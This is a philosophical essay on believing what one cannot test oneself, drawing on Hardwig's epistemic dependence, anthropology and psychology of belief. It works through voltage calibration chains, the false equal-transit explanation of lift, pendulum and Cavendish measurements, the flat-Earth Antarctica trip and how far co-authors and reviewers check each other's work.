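# Believing what one cannot test: trust in authorities and ideas of rationality

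## The argument that most beliefs about the world are taken on trust

Most adults in industrial countries believe that their wall sockets carry a certain voltage (roughly 230 volts in Europe and 120 in North America), that aeroplane wings produce lift, and that any two masses attract each other. Hardly any of them have measured the voltage of a socket or the force on a wing, or detected the pull between two lumps of lead. They learned these things at school, read them, or heard them from people who had.

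Philosophers use the word *testimony* for anything that one person tells another as true, in speech or in writing. They study it as part of epistemology, the study of what knowledge is and when a belief is justified. Psychologists study what makes people believe what they are told. In both disciplines, a *layperson* is someone without the training to judge a question in a given field. Every expert is therefore a layperson in nearly all fields, as a cardiologist is in bridge engineering.

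The argument that most beliefs about the physical world rest on trust runs as follows.

1. People hold far more beliefs about how the world works than any of them could test.
2. A direct test is an observation or experiment that a person carries out and whose result could show the claim to be false. Most such tests need equipment, training and time that the person does not have.
3. So most of these beliefs rest on testimony.
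4. So judging a claim of this kind usually means judging the person or institution that makes it.

The first premise concerns a person's beliefs taken together. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed some things he believed without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needed its carburetor rebuilt. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not gather it for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

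Hardwig supported the second premise with a passage from *Meaning* (1977), by Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch. They attack the popular picture of science as a stock of facts that anybody can verify, and imagine a layperson given free use of an observatory or a chemical laboratory. The layperson would not know how to use the instruments and might well wreck them before making a single observation. If the layperson did manage an observation and it contradicted the textbook, they would be right to assume they had made a mistake, as students do while they are learning. This last point is the most damaging, because if the observer would rightly throw out any unwelcome result, the observation could not show the claim to be false and so was never a direct test. Astronomy and chemistry are hard cases, though, and some physical claims can be tested with much simpler equipment.

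The second premise supports the third less well than it appears to, because people also form beliefs without testing or being told, by seeing that the coat is on its hook, remembering or inferring. Nobody has counted beliefs, and if every glance around a kitchen adds a few dozen, it may well be false that most beliefs are taken on trust. The inference is much stronger for general claims about how things work. Anyone can see that aeroplanes stay up, but people learn from others that the air pushes on the wing with a force equal to the aircraft's weight in level flight.

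The fourth line has a gap too, since a listener can also judge a claim by whether it fits with their other beliefs. But many of those beliefs came from testimony. Rejecting the experts does not end this dependence on testimony. *Believing to belong*, a paper on polarized scientific questions, points out that people who deny a scientific consensus and people who accept it are both weighing testimony on matters in which they have no expertise.

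### Hardwig's formula

Hardwig described the relation between the two parties as one in which B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, where p is any claim for which evidence exists. A has that evidence, while B only has reason to think that A carried out the inquiry that would produce it. A need not be an expert. In Hardwig's first example, A is a service station attendant who checks the oil and reports that it is fine.

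The gap between A and B is wider when A is an expert, and Hardwig distinguished four ways in which the layperson may lack the evidence. B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the merits of the evidence it produced, and may not even understand that evidence or see how it supports p. A layperson can lack the evidence in some of these ways but not others. Hardwig expected to be able to follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but not to judge whether its methods were any good. After a losing struggle with first-year calculus, Hardwig believed that even unlimited effort might not be enough to understand relativity. By contrast, a householder who has never measured a socket may lack little more than a meter and some instruction.

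Epistemologists call this condition *epistemic dependence*, which means holding a belief when other people have the evidence for it. A person or institution is an *epistemic authority* for someone who takes its word as a reason to believe something because it is better placed to know. *Deference* means adopting the authority's view in place of one's own judgment. Hardwig thought a belief held in this way could be perfectly rational.

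B usually cannot avoid relying on others by checking up on A. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other physicians about the cardiologist's standing, but the formula then becomes "B has reasons to trust C's reasons for trusting A." The patient may well end up with a better doctor, but is now relying on two people instead of one. So the judging of sources in the fourth line of the argument also depends largely on testimony.

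### Whether B's reasons are evidence for p

Hardwig went further and argued that B's reasons for trusting A are evidence that A knows the subject, not evidence for p. Hardwig reasoned that the case for p gets no stronger when B discovers that A has evidence for it, and that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish p by finding out what people believe about it. A footnote adds a case in which two experts disagree: A has evidence for p, C has evidence against it, and B sides with A purely on trust. Hardwig argued that A's evidence counts against C's, and that B's reasons for trusting A add nothing to it.

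Hardwig anticipated the natural objection that evidence for p is whatever makes p more probable, and that a competent person's word does this. Suppose that inspectors pass the wiring in 90 of every 100 houses where it is sound, and in 10 of every 100 where it is not. An owner who began with even odds and hears that the wiring has passed should now be 90 per cent confident that it is sound. The owner seems to have learned something about the wiring, not only about the inspector. The objection also seems to weaken the footnoted case. B has only two opposed verdicts to go on, but if A has the better record, that should affect what B believes.

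Much of the disagreement is about the word "evidence". Hardwig means the data and arguments that bear on p, and B's trust adds nothing to those. The objector means anything that should change B's confidence. The difference matters in practice, because someone who has already worked through A's data should not count A's endorsement as if it were a second experiment. Hardwig's fallback claim, that B's reasons depend on A's, holds under either meaning and is enough for most of the paper.

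### Rain and atoms

Anthropologists arrived at a similar argument while asking why people in other societies believe in witchcraft and rain magic. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who did fieldwork in Central Africa, believed that rain has physical causes, but admitted that he knew little meteorology and had worked out none of it from observation. The idea was part of English culture long before he was born, and acquiring it took little more than learning the language. A person born where people believe that ritual brings rain picks up that belief in the same way, so neither belief is a sign of the believer's intelligence. The philosopher H. O. Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, summarizes the argument as attributing the difference to forms of society rather than to brains. Evans-Pritchard still thought the scientific belief was better, because only the scientific account agreed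 with the facts.

Robin Horton (1967) argues in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* that Westerners, too, often accept theories on trust. Most of the article is about what separates traditional from scientific cultures, which Horton says is awareness of alternatives to the established theories. This awareness is slight in "closed" cultures and highly developed in "open" ones. But Horton adds that the open outlook has only a weak hold outside the academic disciplines. Moderately educated Westerners know a "garbled and watered-down" atomic theory of matter, but they often accept it for the same reason a young African villager accepts what an elder teaches. Both defer to "the accredited agents of tradition". Westerners who learn the theory seldom learn the rules by which scientists accept or reject one.

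Critics have disputed Horton's larger thesis that African traditional thought and Western science resemble each other as theories. *Horton Revisited* accepts the resemblance for the empirical, protoscientific and metaphysical parts of African thought but denies it for religious expression. Horton's remark about laypeople does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because it concerns why people accept theories, not what the theories are like. The remark's weakness is that Horton offered no data to support it.

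Shtulman (2010), in *Confidence without Competence in the Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, later asked American undergraduates why they believed in six scientific entities, such as electrons and black holes, and in any of twelve supernatural ones, such as ghosts and karma, that they accepted. The analysis covered just over a hundred students, all of whom believed in at least three of the supernatural items.

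| Kind of reason given | Scientific beliefs | Supernatural beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: a fact that supports the belief | 28% | 11% |
| Deferential: a source, a creed or unspecified "evidence" | 54% | 47% |
| Subjective: intuition, wish or personal experience | 18% | 42% |

One student believed in black holes because they trusted a physics teacher, whom they named. This is close to what Horton described. Shtulman's conclusion that the students' scientific beliefs were no more epistemologically sound than their supernatural ones is harder to accept. Students cited evidence more than twice as often for the scientific items as for the supernatural ones. The coding also counted "there is scientific evidence" as deference, though students who wrote this may have been able to name some. The main problem is that Shtulman counted only evidential reasons as sound, which assumes that deferring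 to a physics teacher is no sounder than deferring to a creed. Hardwig would have asked whether the student had good reasons to think that the teacher, or someone the teacher relied on, had good reasons for the belief.

### Two kinds of correction

People also revise their beliefs, and two kinds of feedback can lead them to do so. *Empirical feedback* is correction by what happens when a person acts on a belief or uses it to make a prediction. For example, a cook who thinks a hot pan has cooled learns otherwise by touching it. *Social feedback* is other people's approval or disapproval, as when a teacher marks a pupil wrong for writing that gravity pushes things apart.

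The psychologist Leon Festinger (1950), in *Informal Social Communication*, placed beliefs on a scale from those a person can test physically to those that depend on other people's agreement. A person who wonders whether a surface is fragile can hit it with a hammer, and if it shatters, it makes little difference if somebody insists that it is unbreakable. A person who feels that the country would be better off if the loser of an election had won has no such test. That belief seems valid to its holder to the extent that it is shared by people in a group whose opinion the holder regards as relevant. In Festinger's 1954 theory, which the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes* summarizes, people first try to check their opinions by objective means and tend to compare themselves with others when those means are unavailable.

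Where voltage and gravity fall on this scale depends on the person. They are as physical as the fragile surface, and instruments can measure them, but they are nearer the election end for someone who has no instrument or could not trust its reading. This fits Shtulman's results, in which students' confidence in their beliefs correlated with their estimates of how many other Americans agreed, and not with their ability to cite evidence.

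Daily life gives some empirical feedback about such things, but it is imprecise. A person who thinks that the socket carries 400 volts can make tea every morning without noticing the mistake. Someone who plugs a North American kettle into a European socket will learn that the voltage is too high for it when the kettle overheats.

Social feedback still has value. A teacher's corrections indirectly convey the results of other people's experiments. The value of such feedback depends on whether the people approving or disapproving, or someone they learned from, ever faced empirical feedback on the point. Applause for a flattering falsehood isn't based on any experiment, but it may feel much the same to the recipient as a competent physicist's approval.

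### Learned through others, made true by others

Learning physical facts from other people does not make those facts a product of society, though some people conclude that it does. They confuse socially mediated beliefs with socially constructed facts. A belief is *socially mediated* when a person learned it through others, while a fact is *socially constructed* when other people's beliefs or agreements make it true. Money is the usual example of social construction. The Wikipedia article *Social constructionism* uses it, explaining that currency has value because people have agreed to give it value. Banknotes would stop being money if everyone stopped treating them as money, but a finger in a socket would get the same shock even if everyone stopped believing in electric current.

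The first idea does not imply the second, because the first is about how a belief reached a person and the second is about what would have to change for the belief to be false. Either can hold without the other. The value of a banknote is socially constructed, yet anybody can test it by trying to buy bread. Nearly everyone accepts on trust that two lumps of lead attract each other, though the attraction does not depend on agreement. People also learn true and false claims in the same ways. If being passed on made a claim true, two teachers who taught opposite things would both be right.

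Agreement settles some things about the physical world, mostly words and standards. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett (2020) observes that people can disagree about whether a body of water is a pond or a lake, but it is never a mountain. A viral video might persuade millions that it is a mountain, but that would not make it one. Similarly, people chose the size of the volt and the standard voltage of the grid, but those choices do not determine what voltage a badly wired socket delivers.

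The philosopher Peter Winch raised a subtler difficulty. Evans-Pritchard had said that scientific explanations, unlike magical ones, accord with reality. Winch replied that this claim has meaning only if one can specify a reality independent of both practices, and that Evans-Pritchard had taken the scientific notion of reality and measured magic by it. Mounce accepts the argument but thinks it proves only that magic may have its own concept of reality. To find out whether it does, one has to look at the practice. The Azande, the Central African people whom Evans-Pritchard studied, consult an oracle by giving a substance called *benge* to a fowl and reading the answer from whether the bird dies. They check the answer by putting the question the other way round with a second fowl. When a pronouncement turns out false, they explain the failure, saying perhaps that the *benge* was bad or that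 sorcery had influenced the oracle. Mounce argues that neither the check nor the excuses would make sense unless the Azande took the oracle to be reporting something that was true whether or not the oracle said it.

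## What one person can test: voltage, lift and gravity

Polanyi and Prosch used the examples of an observatory and a chemical laboratory, where a layperson would be lost. Voltage, lift and gravity are easier, because a person can test something about each with a cheap meter, a sheet of paper and a weight on a string. How much they can test depends on the part of the belief. A belief such as "wings produce lift" combines an effect that people can notice, the size of that effect, and an explanation of why it happens.

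| Example | Effect | Quantity | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | A kettle plugged into a socket heats up | About 230 volts in Europe, 120 in North America | A difference in electric potential drives charge through the kettle |
| Lift | An aeroplane stays up | An upward force equal to the aircraft's weight in level flight | The wing bends the airflow, which leaves lower pressure above it than below |
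| Gravity | A dropped cup falls | An acceleration of about 9.81 m/s² near the ground | Masses attract each other (Newton) or curve spacetime (Einstein) |

Nearly everyone has observed the three effects. The quantities take some equipment and care, and the explanations are the hardest part to test.

### Voltage and the chain behind the meter

A plug-in meter that costs less than a restaurant meal displays the voltage of a socket. A European who expects about 230 volts and reads 231 has tested that belief directly, since the meter could have shown 120. Polanyi and Prosch would reply that a layperson who saw 120 would blame the meter. But the layperson can check the reading with a kettle. A kettle's heating power rises with the square of the voltage, so at 120 volts a kettle built for 230 would have about 27 per cent of its normal power and take nearly four times as long to boil. If it boils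 as fast as usual, the meter is probably broken.

So a layperson can tell 230 volts from 120. Telling 230 from 231 is harder, because it depends on the meter's *calibration*, which means comparing an instrument with a more accurate one and correcting the difference. Leech (2001), in *Economic Impact Assessment of the NIST's Josephson Volt Standard Program*, describes how American industry does this. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains the country's standard volt. From the bottom up, the chain looks roughly like this:

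1. A technician compares the instrument in use with a *working standard*, typically a solid-state device that puts out a steady voltage.
2. The local laboratory compares its working standard with a *transfer standard*, a device that travels between sites.
3. The company's central laboratory compares the transfer standard with its *golden standard*, the best one it owns.
4. NIST links the golden standard to the national one. It measures a device, sends it to the company to measure, and measures it again when it comes back, which shows whether the device changed on the way.

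Leech mentions, without vouching for it, a rule of thumb that each step in a calibration chain makes the result four times less certain. Four steps would multiply the uncertainty by 256. According to figures in NIST's *A Primary Voltage Standard for the Whole World*, the standards at the top are accurate to about one part in a billion, so the uncertainty after four steps would be only about 0.00006 volts at 230 volts. A cheap meter can easily be wrong by a volt or two, and almost none of that error would come from a complete chain.

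The householder cannot see whether the chain is complete, or whether anybody compared this model of meter with anything. An official-looking number on the box is not proof of either. In *GMP 13* (2019), a guide for calibration laboratories, NIST defines traceability as a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" and warns that a NIST test number is no evidence that another organization's measurement is traceable. The householder could ask for the documents, but those are also testimony.

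Until 1972 the American standard volt came from a bank of Weston cells, batteries whose voltage drifted, depended heavily on temperature and sometimes jumped without warning. NIST replaced them with the *Josephson junction*, two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. When microwaves of frequency f reach a junction, the voltage across it settles on exact steps. The first step is V = f/K, where K, the Josephson constant, is about 483,598 gigahertz per volt. At 20 gigahertz one junction gives about 41 millionths of a volt, so a 10-volt standard needs roughly 240,000 of them in series. NIST's chip has about 300,000 and works only at very low temperatures, usually in liquid helium. Fluke, a meter manufacturer, puts the price of a chip at about $50,000.

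The metrologist who lowers the chip into the helium also depends on other people. The value of K comes from the equation K = 2e/h, where e is the charge of the electron and h is Planck's constant. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the ampere* (2019), the official guide to realizing the electrical units, assumes that this equation is accurate, citing a large body of experiments and theory. Almost no metrologist has repeated all that work. The 2019 value of K made the volt smaller by about one part in ten million, or some 25 millionths of a volt at a 230-volt socket.

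Sam Benz, who leads NIST's work on these standards, has found that many laboratories fail to check that their systems are working properly. Benz adds that many people do not realize that precise, reproducible measurements can still be inaccurate. Likewise, a householder who buys two meters from the same factory may find that they agree even though both are wrong.

None of this tests the explanation. Someone who believes, as many pupils do, that a lamp uses up electric current will measure the same voltage as an electrical engineer. To find the mistake, they would need another experiment, such as measuring the current on both sides of a battery-powered bulb and seeing that it is the same.

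### Lift and the explanation in the textbooks

A passenger can easily observe the lift on an airliner but would find it hard to measure. They can calculate it, because lift balances weight in level flight, but the calculation relies on Newton's laws and the manufacturer's figure for the weight. A kite flyer can measure the pull on the string directly by tying it to a luggage scale, although that pull combines lift with drag.

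Most people who think they know why wings work have learned a false explanation. According to this explanation, the upper surface of a wing is longer than the lower one, and air that divides at the front edge has to meet again at the back, so the air on top must travel faster. By Bernoulli's equation, faster air has lower pressure, so the higher pressure underneath pushes the wing up. Babinsky (2003), in *How do wings work?*, notes that many textbooks contain this "equal transit time" explanation and that, as far as Babinsky knows, the Royal Air Force's instruction manuals use it too. In the University of Cambridge's *How wings really work*, Babinsky, an engineer at Cambridge, recalls that about 95 per cent of an audience raise their hands when asked whether they have heard it, and that only a handful know it is wrong.

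The main mistake is the idea that the air split by the wing has to meet again at the back edge. Babinsky filmed a line of smoke passing a wing section in a wind tunnel, and the smoke that went over the top reached the back edge clearly before the smoke that went underneath. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* adds that a calculation based on equal times gives much less lift than engineers measure, because the air on top moves much faster than the theory requires.

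Wings do not need a longer upper surface either. Some modern low-drag wings have a longer lower surface, and aeroplanes can fly upside down. NASA's simplest counterexample is a paper aeroplane, whose wings are flat sheets with the same length above and below. Generations of children have flown paper aeroplanes without noticing that the flights refute this part of the explanation, because a flight tests a theory only for someone who has the theory in mind and has worked out what it predicts.

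One popular demonstration seems to support the false explanation. A teacher holds a sheet of paper by its near edge so that it droops, and blows across the top. The paper rises, and the teacher says this is because the fast air above has a lower pressure than the still air below. Babinsky tests this by letting the sheet hang straight down and blowing along one side. If the teacher were right, the sheet would move towards the stream of air, but it stays where it is. Bernoulli's equation relates speed and pressure along a single streamline, the path a small parcel of air follows, and the blown air is not on the same streamline as the air on the other side of the paper. The drooping sheet rises because it is curved and the moving air follows the curve.

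Babinsky's own explanation starts from this curvature. By Newton's second law, a parcel of air can only follow a bend if a force pushes it towards the inside. With friction and gravity left out, this force has to come from a difference in pressure, so the pressure must be higher on the outside of the bend. In symbols,

dp/dn = ρv²/R

where dp/dn is the change in pressure per metre moved outwards, ρ the density of the air, v its speed and R the radius of the bend. For air of density 1.2 kg/m³ that follows a bend of radius 10 metres at 70 metres per second, the pressure changes by about 590 pascals per metre, or 0.6 per cent of atmospheric pressure.

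This also applies to a thin, curved wing. Far above the wing, the air is at atmospheric pressure. Closer to the wing, the streamlines bend more sharply over it, and the pressure falls all the way down to the upper surface. Below the wing, the streamlines also bend more sharply as they get closer to it, but the pressure rises all the way up to the lower surface. This pressure difference between the two surfaces produces the lift.

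The new explanation does not cover why the air follows the surface. Babinsky says that this depends on friction but does not explain how. Readers who follow the argument have a much better explanation than before, but they have taken the part about friction on trust, and the smoke film too unless they have a wind tunnel. They can try the hanging sheet of paper themselves.

The equal-time explanation probably lasted because so much of it is true. The air above the wing moves faster, its pressure is lower, and the wing lifts. A pilot could believe the false part for a whole career and never see it contradicted, because the aeroplane flies the same way whatever the pilot believes. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand such mechanisms, which gives them little reason to look for a mistake.

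### Gravity on a string

Gravity is the best of the three for a home experiment, because a layperson can measure the quantity with a ruler and a stopwatch. The experimenter hangs a small, heavy weight on a thread, with 1.00 metre from the pivot to the centre of the weight, pulls it a few degrees to one side and lets go. For small swings, the time T for one swing there and back depends on the length L and the acceleration due to gravity g:

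T = 2π√(L/g), so g = 4π²L/T²

If 20 swings take 40.12 seconds, T is 2.006 seconds and g is 39.48 × 1.00 / 4.024, or about 9.81 m/s².

The second decimal place is partly luck. A timing error of 0.2 seconds in 40 is half a per cent, and because the formula squares T, it makes g wrong by one per cent, or 0.1 m/s². Timing 100 swings reduces the error in g to 0.02 m/s². Releasing the weight from 20 degrees instead of a few makes each swing take about 0.8 per cent longer and lowers the calculated g to 9.66 m/s². The method is still far better than timing a falling cup, because the cup takes only 0.64 seconds to drop two metres.

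The pendulum formula usually comes from a book, so the experiment still relies partly on testimony. Parts of the formula are easy to test, though. A heavier weight should make no difference to the period, and a string four times as long should double it. Checking the factor of 4π² is harder, because it requires either learning enough calculus to derive it or finding g in some other way.

The pendulum measures how quickly things accelerate downwards in one place. It would swing the same way if only the Earth attracted things, so it gives no evidence that two lumps of lead attract each other.

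Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1797 and 1798. He hung a wooden rod about 1.8 metres long from a wire, with a ball of roughly 0.7 kilograms at each end, and brought two balls of about 158 kilograms close to them. He calculated the pull on each small ball from how far the wire twisted, and it was around one fifty-millionth of the ball's weight. Even a slight draught could have hidden it, so he closed up the room, moved the large balls from outside and watched the rod through telescopes. Physics students now repeat the experiment with ready-made equipment. But a layperson who built a balance in a garage and saw the rod turn would have to rule out air currents, static electricity and magnetism before attributing the movement to gravity.

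One person can partly test the inverse-square law, the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the ground is, so the Earth's pull there should be 3,600 times weaker, giving an acceleration of 9.81/3,600, or about 0.0027 m/s². One can also calculate this acceleration from the Moon's orbit. An object moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². For a radius of 384,400 kilometres and a period of 27.3 days, this also comes to about 0.0027 m/s². Anyone can do the sums, and a patient person can time the Moon against the stars, but nearly everyone will rely on astronomers for its distance.

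A person timing a pendulum at home can't tell whether Newton's theory of gravity or general relativity is right, because the two predict the same period to many more decimal places than a stopwatch can show. Physicists distinguish them using atomic clocks at different heights, for example, or gravitational-wave detectors, which are kilometres long and which no individual could build. Satellite navigation depends on relativity, since its engineers correct the satellites' clocks by about 38 millionths of a second a day. But a driver who finds the right street by phone hasn't tested the theory, because the driver can't switch the correction off and see what goes wrong.

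### What thirty checks are worth

A person who can test only some of a source's claims can use those to judge the source. Suppose someone picks 30 claims at random from a large physics handbook, tests each one properly and finds no mistakes. If a fraction p of the handbook's claims were false, the chance of finding none in 30 checks would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 9.5 per cent. The checker can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 10 per cent, in the sense that a handbook with a higher rate would pass all 30 checks less than one time in twenty.

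Thirty checks are a lot of work for such a weak guarantee. A handbook in which one claim in twenty was false would be nearly useless, yet it would still pass all 30 about one time in five. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate from 10 to 1 per cent takes 299 checks without a mistake, and a single mistake among the 30 raises the limit to about 15 per cent.

A random sample of claims is also hard to get. A layperson who draws the mass of the electron will draw again until something like the boiling point of alcohol comes up. The 30 checks are then evidence only about the handbook's checkable claims, which are likely to be its most accurate, because earlier readers could check them too and would have complained. A textbook with the equal-time explanation of lift could have passed every test its readers could carry out on g and on the boiling points of liquids. A swindler can exploit this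 by being truthful about everything the victim can verify.

Spot checks are still useful when the same people produced the checkable and uncheckable claims by the same methods. If a laboratory measured the densities of copper and iridium on the same balance, an accurate figure for copper is some evidence that its figure for iridium is accurate too. A newspaper's accurate football results are much weaker evidence that its reports of secret negotiations are accurate.

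The checks also have to be able to fail, unlike those of Polanyi and Prosch's layperson. Someone who would blame their own clumsiness for measuring g as 9.4 m/s², and for every other mismatch, learns nothing from 30 successful checks.

### Flat-Earth advocates in Antarctica

Some people refuse to take the shape of the Earth on trust and try to see it for themselves. In *Flat Earth, spirits and conspiracy theories* (Rationale Magazine, 2025), the anthropologist Eli Elster recalls Mike Hughes, who launched himself in a home-made rocket in February 2020, aiming to see from space that the Earth was flat. The rocket crashed and Hughes died.

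Will Duffy, a pastor in Colorado, spent three years preparing a safer test, which took place in December 2024. He took four flat-Earth advocates and four people who accept that the Earth is a globe to Union Glacier, an Antarctic camp that ScienceAlert places 1,138 kilometres from the South Pole. In the usual flat-Earth model, the North Pole is at the centre of a disc, Antarctica is a rim around the edge, and the Sun circles overhead, so it must get dark somewhere on the rim every day. Many flat-Earth advocates denied that Antarctica had a midnight sun. On a tilted globe, the December Sun never sets at Union Glacier, and by simple geometry its lowest point is about 13 degrees above the horizon. *What Happened During Flat-Earthers' "Final Experiment" In Antarctica* (Felton, 2025) reports that Duffy promised to concede that the Earth was flat if the Sun went down.

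The Sun stayed up, and the flat-Earth advocates on the trip accepted that it had. The best known of them, the YouTuber Jeran Campanella, had been "pretty sure" that there was no 24-hour sun, but said on camera, "I honestly now believe there is." According to NewsX, he added that the usual flat-Earth map no longer worked. The Post's *Flat Earthers admit defeat after Antarctica trip proves them wrong* (2024) goes much further in its headline. ExplorersWeb's *Flat Earthers Puzzled by Observable Evidence That the Earth Is Not Flat* reports that Campanella did not think a 24-hour sun ruled out a flat Earth. Austin Whitsitt, another of the four, agreed that the Sun had behaved exactly as the other side predicted, but called this "a singular data point".

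Whitsitt had a point, since one observation can't rule out every flat-Earth model that might be invented afterwards. It can rule out the model that predicted darkness, and it should raise confidence in the one that predicted the result. More observations would help, and they need not be expensive. Felton mentions that a few sticks and their shadows are enough to show the shape of the Earth. This takes at least three sticks, and three friends with telephones could make the measurements in an afternoon. If the Sun is directly overhead at one stick and 7.2 degrees from the vertical at another, 800 kilometres due north, the Earth could be a globe 40,000 kilometres around, or it could be flat with a small Sun about 6,300 kilometres up. A third stick, 6,670 kilometres north of the first, distinguishes the two models, because the Sun should be 60 degrees from the vertical there on the globe and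 only about 46 on the flat Earth.

Many people who followed the trip from home rejected even the midnight sun. ExplorersWeb reports that some livestream viewers discussed green screens and called Campanella a "shill", as he had predicted. According to *The Final Experiment*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, Whitsitt spent hours answering claims of fakery while former supporters kept calling him a liar.

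The travellers had made a direct test, but the viewers had only the travellers' testimony and some video. The viewers were right in principle to ask whether the witnesses were reliable, but they answered the question wrongly. Campanella and Whitsitt had built up their audiences by arguing against the globe, so they had every reason to deny the midnight sun if they could. This made their reports more credible than Duffy's. The viewers instead took the unwelcome report as proof that the witnesses were corrupt. Anyone who treats every witness this way cannot learn of their own mistakes from others.

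### When experience seems to support a false belief

Researchers have often explained beliefs like these by cognitive biases or the wish to fit in with a group. *Conspiracy Theory as Individual and Group Behavior*, a study by Fernbach and Bogard based on a flat-Earth conference, stresses faulty belief updating and the role of the community. Elster and Singh (2025) argue in *How experience shapes extraordinary beliefs*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, that these accounts neglect people's own experience. In their view, flat-Earth advocates hold their belief partly because the evidence seems to them to support it, just as other people do with ordinary beliefs.

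Elster and Singh distinguish three ways that experience can shape belief. First, it can make some false beliefs more plausible than others. There is a large flat-Earth community but no comparable cone-Earth or cube-Earth community because, according to Elster, the ground looks flat. Second, strange experiences can start a belief. People with sleep paralysis wake up unable to move and often feel a threatening presence on their chest, which they may take for a spirit. Third, communities develop practices that produce experiences supporting a belief. Elster, who does fieldwork in Lesotho, describes how a farmer who has had several miscarriages might drink a hallucinogenic brew on a healer's advice and then hear her ancestors explain why she miscarried.

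The comparison with the cone is a good argument about which false beliefs spread, but a weaker one about who will hold them, because the ground looks equally flat to the great majority who believe in a globe. The two groups seem to differ in whom they trust, and the review does allow that biases and social processes work alongside experience. Levy argues in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that some reports of odd beliefs are insincere. That is hard to reconcile with the case of Campanella, who publicly gave up a position knowing that his followers would turn on him for it.

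The flat look of the ground is also much weaker evidence for a flat Earth than it seems. For someone standing on a beach with their eyes 1.7 metres above the water, the horizon on a globe the size of the Earth is about 4.7 kilometres away, and the surface curves down by only 1.7 metres over that distance. The sea would look flat from there on either a disc or a globe, so its appearance gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other. The teacher who blew over the drooping paper made the same mistake by treating a result that both explanations predicted as proof of one.

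## How an experimental result reaches people who were not there

The viewers of the Antarctic livestream were one step away from people who had stood under the midnight sun. A layperson who believes something about electrons is usually much further from the experiment. The result passes through the experimenters, their co-authors, the reviewers who advise a journal on whether to publish, later researchers who use the result, a textbook author, and a teacher or journalist. All of them, including the experimenters in the laboratory, check something and take the rest on trust.

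### Ninety-nine authors

In 1983 the journal *Physical Review Letters* published a measurement of how often high-energy light produces charmed particles, which last a tiny fraction of a second. The paper had 99 authors. One of them, the physicist William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how they had done the work.

The published article is three and a half pages long. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the Stanford Linear Accelerator, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups of experimenters analysed the data. They looked at 2.5 million pictures, took measurements on 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charm. The West Coast group alone spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data.

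Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. The few people who had worked most closely on the data wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the analysis and the presentation. So the co-authors checked each other's work by questioning it rather than redoing it. Much depended on judgment, since only 37 of the 47 events passed all the team's criteria for a genuine charm decay, and the team calculated its result from those. An author who had spent the project working on the cameras would largely have had to trust the people who chose the criteria.

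No author could have avoided relying on others by working harder. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the accelerator. A physicist who repeated everything alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete, because Bugg expected another group to have a much better technique within three years.

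This is an extreme case, but Hardwig finds the same dependence in ordinary research. Most footnotes that cite earlier work are appeals to authority, and scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the result is important and something about it seems wrong. Scientists are therefore often laypeople within their own field.

### Who knows the result?

Suppose one physicist has evidence that the detector works, a second has evidence about what the pictures show, and a third combines their conclusions to estimate how long charmed particles last. The third has examined neither the detector nor the pictures. If the estimate is right, who knows it?

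According to Hardwig, either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it. In the second case, the third physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suspected that philosophers would find community knowledge easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence and understand the claim. A footnote mentions a bolder option, that nobody knows such things at all, which would mean that cooperative research hardly ever produces knowledge.

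In one of Hardwig's examples, a person learns from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, but has no idea what either term means. Vicarious knowledge seems strange here mostly because the person doesn't understand the claim. In another example, a cancer researcher tells someone that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. The listener understands this, and we would ordinarily say that they now know it.

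Community knowledge has a different problem, which is that individuals have to act. A patient who refuses laetrile acts on their own belief, and it doesn't help much to say that the patient's community knows laetrile fails but the patient doesn't. Vicarious knowledge therefore looks like the better choice. It is also less radical than Hardwig thought if, as his critics can argue, a competent person's word counts as evidence, because the patient then has indirect evidence. But community knowledge does describe part of the charm experiment correctly, since only the team as a whole could have answered every challenge to the result.

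### What each link checks

The table gives a rough picture of the whole chain, because practice varies between fields and a careful journalist may check more than a careless reviewer.

| Link | Usually checks | Usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Their own part of the apparatus and data | Bought instruments, earlier results, colleagues' parts |
| Co-author | Whether the analysis survives an argument | Work that others on the team did |
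| Reviewer | Whether the method could support the conclusion | That the experiment happened as described |
| Later researcher | Whether work that builds on the result succeeds | Results cited only as background |
| Textbook author | Whether specialists accept the claim | Nearly all the experiments |
| Teacher or journalist | Whether the source is respectable | The result, and often the explanation |

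Reviewers have a reason to be strict, since peer review puts a scientist's work under the scrutiny of rivals (Roush, *Fallibility and Authority*, 2012). But a reviewer mostly sees a manuscript, and even a determined reader often cannot check the data behind it. SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers examined the credibility of social and behavioural science, looked for the data behind 600 published papers and found it for only 24 per cent. When the researchers repeated the original calculations for 143 papers, they got at least approximately the same result for 74 per cent and precisely the same for 54 per cent (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The share with at least approximately the same result was 91 per cent where the original authors had shared both data and code, but 38 per cent where the researchers had to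 rebuild the dataset from public sources, though some of those failures may reflect a vague description of the method and not a mistake in the result.

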